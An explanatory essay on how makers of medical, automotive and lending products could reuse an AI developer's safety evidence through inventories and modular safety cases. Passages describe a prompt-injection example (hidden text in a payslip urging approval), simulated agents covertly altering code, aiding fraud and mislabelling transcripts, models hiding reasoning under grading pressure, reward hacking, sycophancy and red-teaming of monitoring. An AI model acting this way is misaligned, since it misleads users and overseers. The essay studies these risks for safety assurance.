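# Reusing one AI model's safety evidence across medical, automotive and financial regulation

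## One model in three regulated products

A general-purpose AI model is built for many tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. Large language models are the most familiar example. Some of these products can hurt people when they fail, and regulators oversee them. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) reports that general-purpose models are already part of safety-critical systems, from clinical conversational assistants to software that explains an automated car's decisions in real time. The same model can be part of a medical device, a car and a bank's lending process at once, and the three regulators differ in what they accept as proof.

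The company that trains the model (the developer) tests it before release and writes up the results. The device manufacturer, the carmaker and the bank (the product makers) each build the model into a product. Each needs evidence about the model, and none wants to produce all of it from scratch. How much of the developer's evidence can they reuse, and what evidence must each still produce itself?

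### An invented model and its three products

Suppose a developer releases version 1 of a general-purpose model, Model M, and three product makers license it. A device manufacturer builds a triage assistant that reads the symptoms patients type in and tells them whether to seek emergency care. A carmaker builds an in-car assistant that turns speech, such as "pull in after the bridge", into driving commands. A bank builds a credit assistant that reads a loan application and drafts a decision with reasons. A loan officer then signs, changes or discards the draft.

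Suppose Model M sometimes drops a "not" in long or garbled sentences. It might do this when a patient writes that the chest pain has not gone away, when a driver says not to overtake, or when a loan file records that the applicant has not missed a payment. The same fault has very different consequences in each case. The patient may stay at home with a heart attack, and no clinician will look at the exchange. The driver will probably notice within a second or two and may still have time to brake. The loan officer has the file on the desk and can catch the error, though an officer who has signed two hundred good drafts may have stopped checking.

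In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. In the three invented products, the hazards are a patient being advised to stay at home in an emergency, a car starting a manoeuvre its driver forbade, and a bank refusing credit because of a false statement. Safety engineers would call the dropped "not" a possible cause of each hazard rather than a hazard itself. Applying the term to the bank's refusal stretches it a little, because safety engineering developed around physical harm.

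The three products differ in their context of use, meaning who uses the product, for what, under which conditions and with which safeguards. For the triage assistant, that might be an anxious person alone at night with a phone. For the in-car assistant, it includes road noise, a passenger talking and a driver who can brake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployment environment" for nearly the same thing.

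### Evidence about a model, and arguments from it

Bengio and colleagues define an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. The developer of Model M might feed it 5,000 sentences that contain a negation and count how often the output drops the negation. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the model fail. A red team might hide a line of white text in a scanned payslip, instructing Model M to recommend approval. The evaluation measures how often a failure happens, at least for sentences like those in the test, while a successful red-team attack shows only that a failure can happen.

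Developers publish part of this work in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, reports evaluations from before the model's release. A card for Model M might give the results of the negation test and the payslip attack. The evidence file is broader than the card and consists of the evaluations, red-team reports and training documentation for one version of the model, including whatever the developer keeps confidential.

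Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. A finding about what the model refuses to do in one configuration may not hold in the other, so a product maker has to know which one the developer tested.

In sectors that use safety cases, a company has to explain in writing why its test results justify thinking the product is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case, following a UK defence standard, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It has three layers: a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. For the triage assistant, the claim might be that fewer than one emergency patient in a thousand is told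 to do anything less than seek emergency care. The evidence might be results on 20,000 written cases. In the argument, the company would explain why the written cases resemble what frightened people type, why one in a thousand is tolerable, and what catches the remaining errors.

People tend to leave out the argument, which explains how the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to one published AI safety case that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without any reasoning to connect them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid, as a separate component. For the triage assistant, the scope might be adults who write in English and see an emergency number on every screen, and the manufacturer would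 be claiming nothing about use outside it. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

### What each regulator judges

In medicine, the regulator or a body it appoints judges a finished device for a stated medical purpose. The manufacturer submits evidence about that device and, for most products above the lowest risk classes, may not sell it until it is authorised. The product to be authorised here is the triage assistant, because Model M has no medical purpose by itself. Some health products do not go through this review. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and suggests that such tools may warrant safety evaluation before sale,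 as medical devices do.

Vehicles are regulated through either type approval or self-certification. Under type approval, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and the approval covers every car built to that type. The United States uses self-certification. *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, from the federal vehicle-safety agency NHTSA, explains that the manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicle meets the federal standards. NHTSA approves nothing in advance, though it has run a compliance testing programme since 1968. The two forms remain even where the technical rules converge. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, and CTV News reported that countries voted identical texts into two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Members of the 1958 agreement accept one another's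 automated vehicles without further controls. The 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China used for their votes, does not provide for this mutual recognition.

A bank's supervisor oversees the institution continuously. Examiners look at how the bank chooses, tests and monitors the models it relies on, and they can press it to repair or withdraw one. This is not certification in the strict sense, because usually nobody attests that a product like the credit assistant meets a requirement, and there is no date of official approval. The developer's evidence reaches the supervisor, if at all, as part of the bank's explanation of its own judgement.

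Safety cases fit some of these regulatory arrangements better than others. Habli and colleagues trace them to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the disasters of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The idea was that the regulator would set the goal and the operator, who knows the system best, would show how the system meets it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the 2026 driving rules as built around a safety-case approach too. Ordinary US vehicle certification, however, rests on compliance with set standards. Bank supervision developed without safety cases, so a bank examiner would need a safety case for Model M translated into the terms bank supervision uses.

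The safety case method is disputed even where it is established. Habli and colleagues favour it but concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that it can become mere paperwork. An official review highlighted that danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The method is newer still among AI developers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that several leading companies refer to safety cases in their risk frameworks, but that adoption is limited and there is still disagreement over whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

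### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, distinguish "upstream" from "downstream" safety, which is useful for describing the gap between a developer's evidence and a regulator's question. Upstream safety work examines the model's general capabilities, such as whether it could escape human control or help someone make a bioweapon. These questions arise whatever product uses the model, and developers answer them mostly through evaluations, red-teaming and further training. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering. Analysts start from the hazards of one system in its setting, trace what could cause them, and add controls until the risk is acceptable.

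Their example is a humanoid robot, which needs a different safety case in a care home than in a factory, even though the robot itself is identical. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply and pay special attention to its control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone approaches.

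This distinction makes it attractive to reuse Model M's evidence file. All three products contain the same trained model, and its developer has access to training data and internals that no product maker can match. A carmaker would waste effort rediscovering the dropped "not" by experiment when the developer has already measured it. McDermid and colleagues suggest this kind of link, in which developers describe general ways that models go wrong and downstream analysts then ask how each could appear in their own system. One such problem is distributional shift, where the world differs from the training data. For a self-driving car, the analyst would ask whether the change from French to German roads could produce an unsafe trajectory, and then whether the signs differ in size or meaning. McDermid and colleagues say this is still a research proposal.

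Upstream results come without the context needed to estimate risk from them. Red teams may get past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, while downstream engineers may work to a target of one unsafe failure per million hours or fewer. Despite this gap, McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the first figure rules out using the model, because that depends on who can attack the product and what a successful attack achieves. For example, a loan applicant has far more reason to trick the credit assistant than a patient has to trick the triage assistant.

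The two kinds of work also address different harms. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the developer commits to keeping the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. A model could easily meet that objective and still make errors that lead to heart-attack patients being sent home, because each error would harm only one patient.

Carmakers have some experience with "safety elements out of context", the automotive standards' term for parts that engineers analyse before anyone knows which vehicle will use them. One of the York authors advised on one such part, a flat electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Covering every arrangement proved more complex than analysing an actual design would have been. The motor had only a handful of possible arrangements,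 whereas Model M's developer cannot list the model's uses. This is why any reusable claim about Model M will need written conditions, and why engineers have proposed modular safety cases, with one part for the model and another for each product.

Reuse is also complicated by when the evidence is gathered. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers' safety cases rest mostly on tests of a finished model, whereas established practice follows a system from its first design decisions to its retirement. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. They belong to the research community whose methods they defend, so they are not neutral about the proper standard. But while test results from a finished model are the easiest part of an evidence file to pass along, they offer little to a sector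 that asks how the model was built.

### What reuse could save, and what people could miss

The clearest benefit of a common evidence file is less duplicated work. The three product makers would no longer each have to test Model M for dropped negations and hidden instructions, or each send the developer much the same questionnaire. The developer would answer once, and the product makers could concentrate on their own products' conditions, such as road noise, frightened patients or loan files. A small device manufacturer would also gain evidence it could not produce itself, such as a record of the training data. If all three cite the same numbered test result, a correction to it can reach them all quickly.

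The risk is that people will treat a good result on the model as a substitute for testing the product. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. A test of OpenAI's health tool shows that this gap can be wide even within one sector. OpenAI had developed the tool alongside HealthBench, its benchmark for health AI, which includes emergency triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues then gave the tool 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 responses. Among emergencies with a single correct answer, 33 of 64 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

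The 52% comes from 64 responses to only two clinical scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the product fails in emergencies generally. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers forced the product to choose one of four answers, and they tested it at a single point in time, so later versions may do better. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the product never underestimated the urgency. A developer whose evaluation relied on textbook cases would have accurately reported a perfect score, and a device manufacturer who reused that score would have had no warning about the asthma errors.

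Safeguards can vary in the same way. A message offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described thoughts of taking pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same account. A tester who used only the first account would have recorded a pass.

Sharing one evidence file also means that a gap in the evidence can affect all three products. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one underlying flaw makes several systems fail together. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models may share limitations if they learned from the same data, and here all three products use the same model. Suppose that the developer's negation test contained no sentences with two negations, and that Model M handles those badly. The device regulator, the vehicle authority and the bank supervisor could each review their own product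 carefully and still accept the same test result, which an outsider would mistake for three independent checks. None of the three would be well placed to notice the problem because, as McDermid and colleagues point out, sector regulators have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks beyond their own domains.

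## Listing the developer's evidence and what each item shows

Developers write most of their evidence for readers who care about the model itself. A bank that opens the file for Model M may find the one result it needs in a chapter with twenty it doesn't, and a reassuring number may come from an older version of the model. Before anyone reuses the file, someone has to make an inventory of every result in it and what each can support. The developer is the natural choice because it could do the work once for all its customers.

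Each row of the inventory holds one result, because some results in a document can be much more useful than others. The row gives the claim the result supports, the model version and configuration, the test population, the result with its uncertainty, who ran the test, and what the developer withheld. The configuration is everything around the trained model during the test, such as standing instructions, filters and tools. The test population is the inputs, tasks or people the testers drew on.

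Suppose that in Model M's negation test, the developer's staff ran version 1 without filters on 5,000 typed English sentences, each with one negation, and the output dropped the negation 35 times, or 0.7% of the time. If the sentences are a fair sample of such sentences, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1%. The developer publishes the count but keeps the sentences private. The bank can use this result almost directly for typed loan files, but the carmaker can't because its assistant works from speech in a noisy car. The result doesn't transfer directly to medical use either, because frightened patients don't write tidy sentences.

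The entry for who ran the test also needs to show how much access they had, because an outsider who saw only what the company chose to show adds little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on information from the company to a highest level where they could rule out significant deception by it. In January 2026 the paper placed the best current practice at the lowest level and described the top two as not yet feasible. It also recommends that every finding come with explicit assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold.

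### The main kinds of evidence

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also reported that the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, which is closer to the dropped "not" than the other findings are. A carmaker should follow up on that remark but cannot estimate a failure rate from it.

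Misuse evaluations test whether a model would help someone do harm, for example by making a weapon, and whether its safeguards would stop this. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents can still misjudge chest pain. The safeguards may still matter to the triage assistant, because a filter built to catch questions about dangerous pathogens might also block a patient describing an infection.

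Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues something other than what people intended. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. The fraud case would be relevant to a bank. Because all the scenarios were experimental, however, they show that such behaviour can occur but not how often a loan officer would encounter it.

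For health and finance benchmarks, the inventory should list the individual kinds of case tested, not just the subject. These benchmarks look like the easiest evidence to reuse because they share a subject with the product, but performance can vary between cases within that subject. An OpenAI health tool, for example, handled textbook strokes correctly but recommended a doctor's appointment instead of emergency care for worsening asthma, so "emergency triage" would be too coarse an entry.

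For red-team reports, the row has to give the target and the number of attempts. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, November 2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the model's input, as with the doctored payslip. Using developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, it reports that attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 7%. A bank that lets applicants resubmit documents without limit faces a risk closer to 50%, or higher.

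Training documentation can be very general. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Anthropic's description of the data used to train Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The description lists public internet material up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated. The company calls the mix proprietary. The description doesn't show whether the model learned from withdrawn clinical guidelines, so a device manufacturer would have to ask Anthropic.

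The inventory should also include how the developer rewarded the model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 disclosures, discusses training that exposed the model's written reasoning to grading pressure. Bengio and colleagues explain that feedback on written reasoning may lead a model to hide suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output. A bank that planned to supervise the credit assistant by reading its reasoning would want to know about such training before relying on that method.

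### Six rows from Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful test of the method because outside reviewers examined parts of it. The 186-page document assesses catastrophic risks from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The table combines one of Anthropic's central claims with related evidence, including a red-team exercise from METR's *Updates* and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October.

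| Item and who produced it | Claim at issue | Version and configuration | Test population | Result and uncertainty | Withheld or left out | Bearing on the three products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test, METR | The model probably cannot automate research projects of several weeks | Mythos 5, through its programming interface | 38 hard software tasks, plus one open-ended research task | Better than an early version of its predecessor; upper limit unknown | Some background information from Anthropic | None, apart from the remark on nuanced instructions |
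| Alignment assessment, Anthropic | Severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | The models under Anthropic's own alignment tests | "Unlikely", a grade in words | Some examples missing from the public version | None |
| Red-team exercise, METR | Anthropic's monitoring catches misbehaving agents | Internal monitoring and security systems, March 2026 | Three weeks of attacks by one METR staff member | Several new vulnerabilities | METR attacked only a subset of the systems | None; the exercise concerned Anthropic's internal agents |
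| Training-data description, Anthropic | The data came from the listed kinds of source | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not applicable | A list of source types | The exact mix | None for Mythos 5 without a new statement |
| Health or finance benchmark | No claim | – | – | – | Outside the Risk Report's subject | None |
| Review of the misalignment section, METR | Anthropic is right to call the risk low | Models in the August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreement as a best guess, with low confidence in the methods | No redactions to the review | None |

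None of the six rows shows how often the model misjudges an emergency, mishears a driver or misstates a loan file. Anthropic wrote the Risk Report about catastrophes, so this omission is not a flaw. The rows should still stay in the inventory, marked "none", because a manufacturer could otherwise attach the whole report to its submission and look thorough. The device manufacturer and the bank can also use the empty benchmark row to see what to request.

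The version column also shows that some of the evidence may concern a different model from the one a customer uses. Customers cannot license Model 2, which was available only inside Anthropic. A carmaker using Fable would have to check whether a finding about Mythos also applies to Fable.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They took on the work before Anthropic announced closer access for METR's staff. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor wording changes and clarifications after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change their conclusions.

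Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A result of "low" is weak evidence if the method would probably produce it even when the risk was higher. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would gather.

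Anthropic concedes part of this in its Risk Report, where it lists among the limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

An inventory therefore needs to record separately whether a reviewer agrees with a conclusion and what the reviewer thinks of the evidence for it. METR had drawn the same distinction in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A product maker who wrote only "METR agrees" in the result column would omit METR's opinion of the evidence, which is the more useful part of both reviews.

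The reasons for agreement also matter, because an argument based on a model's limited capabilities weakens each time the developer releases a stronger version.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access much like an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the METR staff to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

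METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to the announcement as quoted by Dmytro Sizov (2026) for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

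OpenAI announced a similar programme in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The quality of an assessment depends on more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

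Giving an evaluator deeper access can also leave outsiders with less evidence they can check. In November METR published two assessments based on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. In the companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

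METR dealt with this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its earlier pilot study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states more simply that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Either form would work for the "withheld" column, but "some redactions" alone would be inadequate because the reader could not tell whether the missing material supported the conclusion or undermined it.

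These arrangements are between developers and assessors, so a bank or device manufacturer sees only what those parties publish. The reviews published so far concern catastrophic risk. If the makers of the triage assistant want an embedded assessor to look at asthma cases, they will have to persuade the developer to include those cases in the review's scope.

### Undisclosed methods and weak benchmarks

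Many published results lack the details that an inventory needs. Bengio and colleagues' November 2025 update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI practices under a G7 scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. The update also cites research that found evaluation reports hard to interpret because they omit details. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely judge from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Many of them work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, and would gain from more auditing, but the OECD analysis found similar gaps in disclosure.

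Even fully disclosed test results are poor evidence of safety if the test measures the wrong thing. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that safety benchmarks were immature and had gaps in coverage. Vanschoren cites a survey that includes 144 safety evaluations and notes that many such tests cover only very specific aspects of safety. Many also contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Without standard procedures, developers can game the tests, and nobody can properly compare their scores. The study does not represent the Commission's position, and benchmarks have changed since 2025.

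Vanschoren takes three requirements from a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Internal validity means that the test is accurate in its own setting. If an automatic grader misses one dropped "not" in five, Model M's test, which recorded 35 failures, should have recorded about 44. External validity means that the result holds in real use, which is doubtful when the test uses typed sentences instead of speech over road noise. Reproducibility means that the same inputs under the same conditions give consistent results. The developer can establish internal validity and reproducibility by itself, but for external validity it needs information from the product maker about how people use the product.

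### Common faults in an inventory

The configuration the developer tested is often not the one on sale. The developer may have tested Model M behind a filter that the carmaker switches off to get faster answers, or the bank may add two pages of its own instructions. Sometimes the developer doesn't know that the configurations differ. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Anyone relying on a test of the working filter during those months could have lacked the protection the test showed. A product maker can guard against this cheaply by rerunning a few hundred of the developer's test items on the configuration it has licensed.

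Other rows give a result without a denominator. For example, METR observed that Mythos 5 "occasionally" misread instructions. Bengio and colleagues mention a study that collected over 60,000 successful prompt injections, but they do not give the number of attempts. A denominator can also be wrong. In the staff survey behind Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR found that the company had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. METR also criticised the sample as too small, so even one answer mattered. The row should give successes, failures and missing responses separately.

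A benchmark may also be in the training data, so that the model has in effect seen the answers. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers collect text from the public web and people post test questions there. Suppose 2,000 of Model M's 5,000 negation sentences had been online for a year before training and the other 3,000 were private. If a later version dropped the negation in 4 of the published sentences and 60 of the private ones, its failure rate would be 0.2% on the published sentences and 2% on the private ones. The combined rate of 1.3% would understate how often the model fails on sentences it has not seen. MLCommons, an industry consortium, mixes public and private prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark to prevent gaming. The inventory should report the two groups separately, with the date each test item became public and the date the developer stopped collecting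 training data.

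## Dividing the safety case into a shared part and a sector part

Once the inventory is finished, someone still has to argue from its results that the product is safe. In a modular safety case, the developer writes a shared part about the model alone, and each product maker writes a sector part about its own product. Joining the two parts is the difficult step, because someone has to check the developer's assumptions in every product.

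### Modules, interfaces and contracts

Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) sets out the rules in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021). Claims go in rectangles and references to evidence go in circles. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims gives the reasoning that connects them, and other symbols hold context and assumptions. For the triage assistant, the top rectangle might read "The triage assistant is acceptably safe for adults who type in English". A parallelogram below it would read "argument over each hazard", followed by one rectangle per hazard and eventually a circle citing the 20,000 written cases. A chain of support must not loop back on itself, since a claim cannot be evidence for itself. SCSC also points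 out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

Authors can divide a large diagram into modules. Someone writing one module can cite a claim from another without copying the argument beneath it. The bank could put "Model M rarely agrees with a false statement" in its own diagram and label the claim with the name of the developer's module, which contains the supporting argument.

The bank can do this without seeing the whole module, because the developer publishes an interface. The interface lists the claims and evidence that others may cite, the context and assumptions behind those claims, and any claims that someone else still has to support. A module can have several interfaces, so the developer could show the carmaker less than it shows the device manufacturer and keep commercially sensitive reasoning out of both interfaces. But under SCSC's rules, any interface that includes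 a claim should also include its assumptions.

Those assumptions are the conditions of use. The developer takes them for granted, and each product maker has to show that they hold in its product. In GSN, the developer can write a condition either as an assumption, which GSN defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, or as a claim marked "to be supported by contract". The marked claim is better for a shared part because the diagram shows it as unsupported until a product maker supplies the support. An assumption looks the same in the diagram whether or not anyone has checked it.

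A contract, often just a table, records how one module supports another. SCSC gives four steps for preparing one:

1. Match each claim that needs support with a claim that offers it.
2. Check that the two claims have compatible contexts.
3. Check that everything cited really exists in the other module.
4. Check that the support is sufficient.

SCSC illustrates the context check with a product that needs a property seven days a week and a supporting module that covers it only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid, however good the weekday evidence is. Other mismatches are harder to spot, such as a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the product's. With Model M, the developer might have tested full-length answers, while the carmaker cuts every answer to ten words.

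Two modules may support each other as long as the support isn't circular. It would be circular if nobody had tested the bank's filter for hidden instructions, but the developer assumed the filter catches them and the bank trusted it because the developer reports few successful attacks.

### The four arguments of the BIG structure

Habli and colleagues use four GSN modules to lay out a complete AI safety case, which they call the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") Argument. McDermid and colleagues sketch the same modules.

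The general-purpose model argument covers the model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Its top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause such an outcome, that controls prevent it, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or that a credible AI adviser has judged the model safe. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of the last argument because the adviser may share the model's flaws.

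The purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained and tested for one job. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can be dangerous, and the system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the system's inputs and penalized abrupt dose changes during training, the figure fell to 8%. The developer of a general-purpose model would have no reason to add that penalty, because the hazard appears only when someone uses the model to choose doses.

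The system safety argument covers everything around the model, including sensors, monitoring software and staff. It must also cover what happens when the product leaves its intended operating conditions. The ethics argument sits above it and concerns who benefits and who bears the risk. One of its claims is that no group bears risk without any benefit. The bank would have to address that claim for applicants whom the credit assistant wrongly turns down.

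For Model M, the general-purpose argument is the shared part, and the other three arguments make up each sector part. A product maker that changes the model takes on more of the work. If the bank connects Model M to a searchable library of its lending rules, for example, Habli and colleagues would have the bank justify that addition in the purpose-specific argument. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins and colleagues build on the BIG Argument to address companies that integrate closed-source models into safety-critical products, as all three product makers here do.

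The structure's general-purpose argument follows developers' current practice and concentrates on dangerous capabilities, so it has no obvious place for ordinary errors, such as the model leaving out the word "not". To be useful to medical, automotive and financial regulators, the shared part would also need claims about the model's ordinary reliability.

### Templates for the wording

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and derives templates for claims, arguments and evidence. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. A marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as something already in use. This kind of claim might suit the bank if it has a record of the errors in drafts that loan officers wrote themselves. A capability-limited claim relies on something the system cannot do, such as connect to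 the internet.

A constrained claim suits the shared part because it holds only within stated limits. In the paper's example, a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources, and a product maker can check each of those limits.

These templates save more writing than testing. Lee and colleagues describe their modules as reusable across systems once the author has substituted the specific claim and the evidence, so a carmaker may reuse the developer's wording but still have to replace all the evidence. They also warn that a model's behaviour depends so heavily on its instructions, connected tools and retrieved documents that nobody can assess its safety properties apart from the surrounding system. If that is right, the developer's evidence supports a shared claim only in the configuration the developer tested.

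### From deviation classes to hazards

McDermid and colleagues want developers to describe to product makers the general ways a model can go wrong, which they call "deviation classes". One is distributional shift. Another is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

They suggest turning a class into concrete hazards by adapting the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries. For each flow in a plant, such as coolant in a pipe, engineers use a list of guidewords to ask what would happen if the flow were missing (omission), present when it should not be (commission), too strong (too much) or the wrong substance (other than). Analysts have already adapted the method to software and to the perception systems of self-driving cars.

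Sycophancy, or unwarranted agreement with the user, can be a deviation class for the three invented products. The "flow" is what the model confirms or corrects when a user expresses a view.

| Guideword | Triage assistant | In-car assistant | Credit assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: a needed correction is missing | A patient calls chest pain heartburn, and the assistant asks nothing about other symptoms | A driver says the next lane is clear, and the assistant does not mention the motorcycle on the sensors | An officer calls the applicant's income steady, and the draft leaves out a six-month gap |
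| Commission: the model agrees when it should not | A patient suggests waiting until Monday, and the assistant approves | A driver says there is room to overtake, and the assistant sends the command | An officer remarks that the file looks like a refusal, and the draft refuses a sound applicant |
| Too much: the model exaggerates the user's view | A patient worries about a mild rash, and the assistant advises an ambulance | A driver complains about the speed, and the car brakes hard | An officer mentions one late payment, and the draft describes a habit of not paying |
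| Other than: the model acts on the user's mistake | A patient blames a panic attack, and the assistant offers breathing exercises instead of triage | A driver names the wrong exit, and the car turns into a works entrance | An officer confuses two applicants, and the draft cites the other person's debts |

The product makers would need different controls. The device manufacturer could have the triage assistant ask a fixed set of questions about danger signs, whatever the patient believes. The carmaker could use separate driving software to block any manoeuvre that the sensors show to be unsafe. The bank has a harder problem because its main safeguard is the loan officer. The officer has a fair chance of noticing a dropped "not", but is the person least likely to object when the model agrees with the officer's own mistake. The bank might have to keep the officer's opinion out of the model's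 input until the draft is finished, or have a colleague review some of the files.

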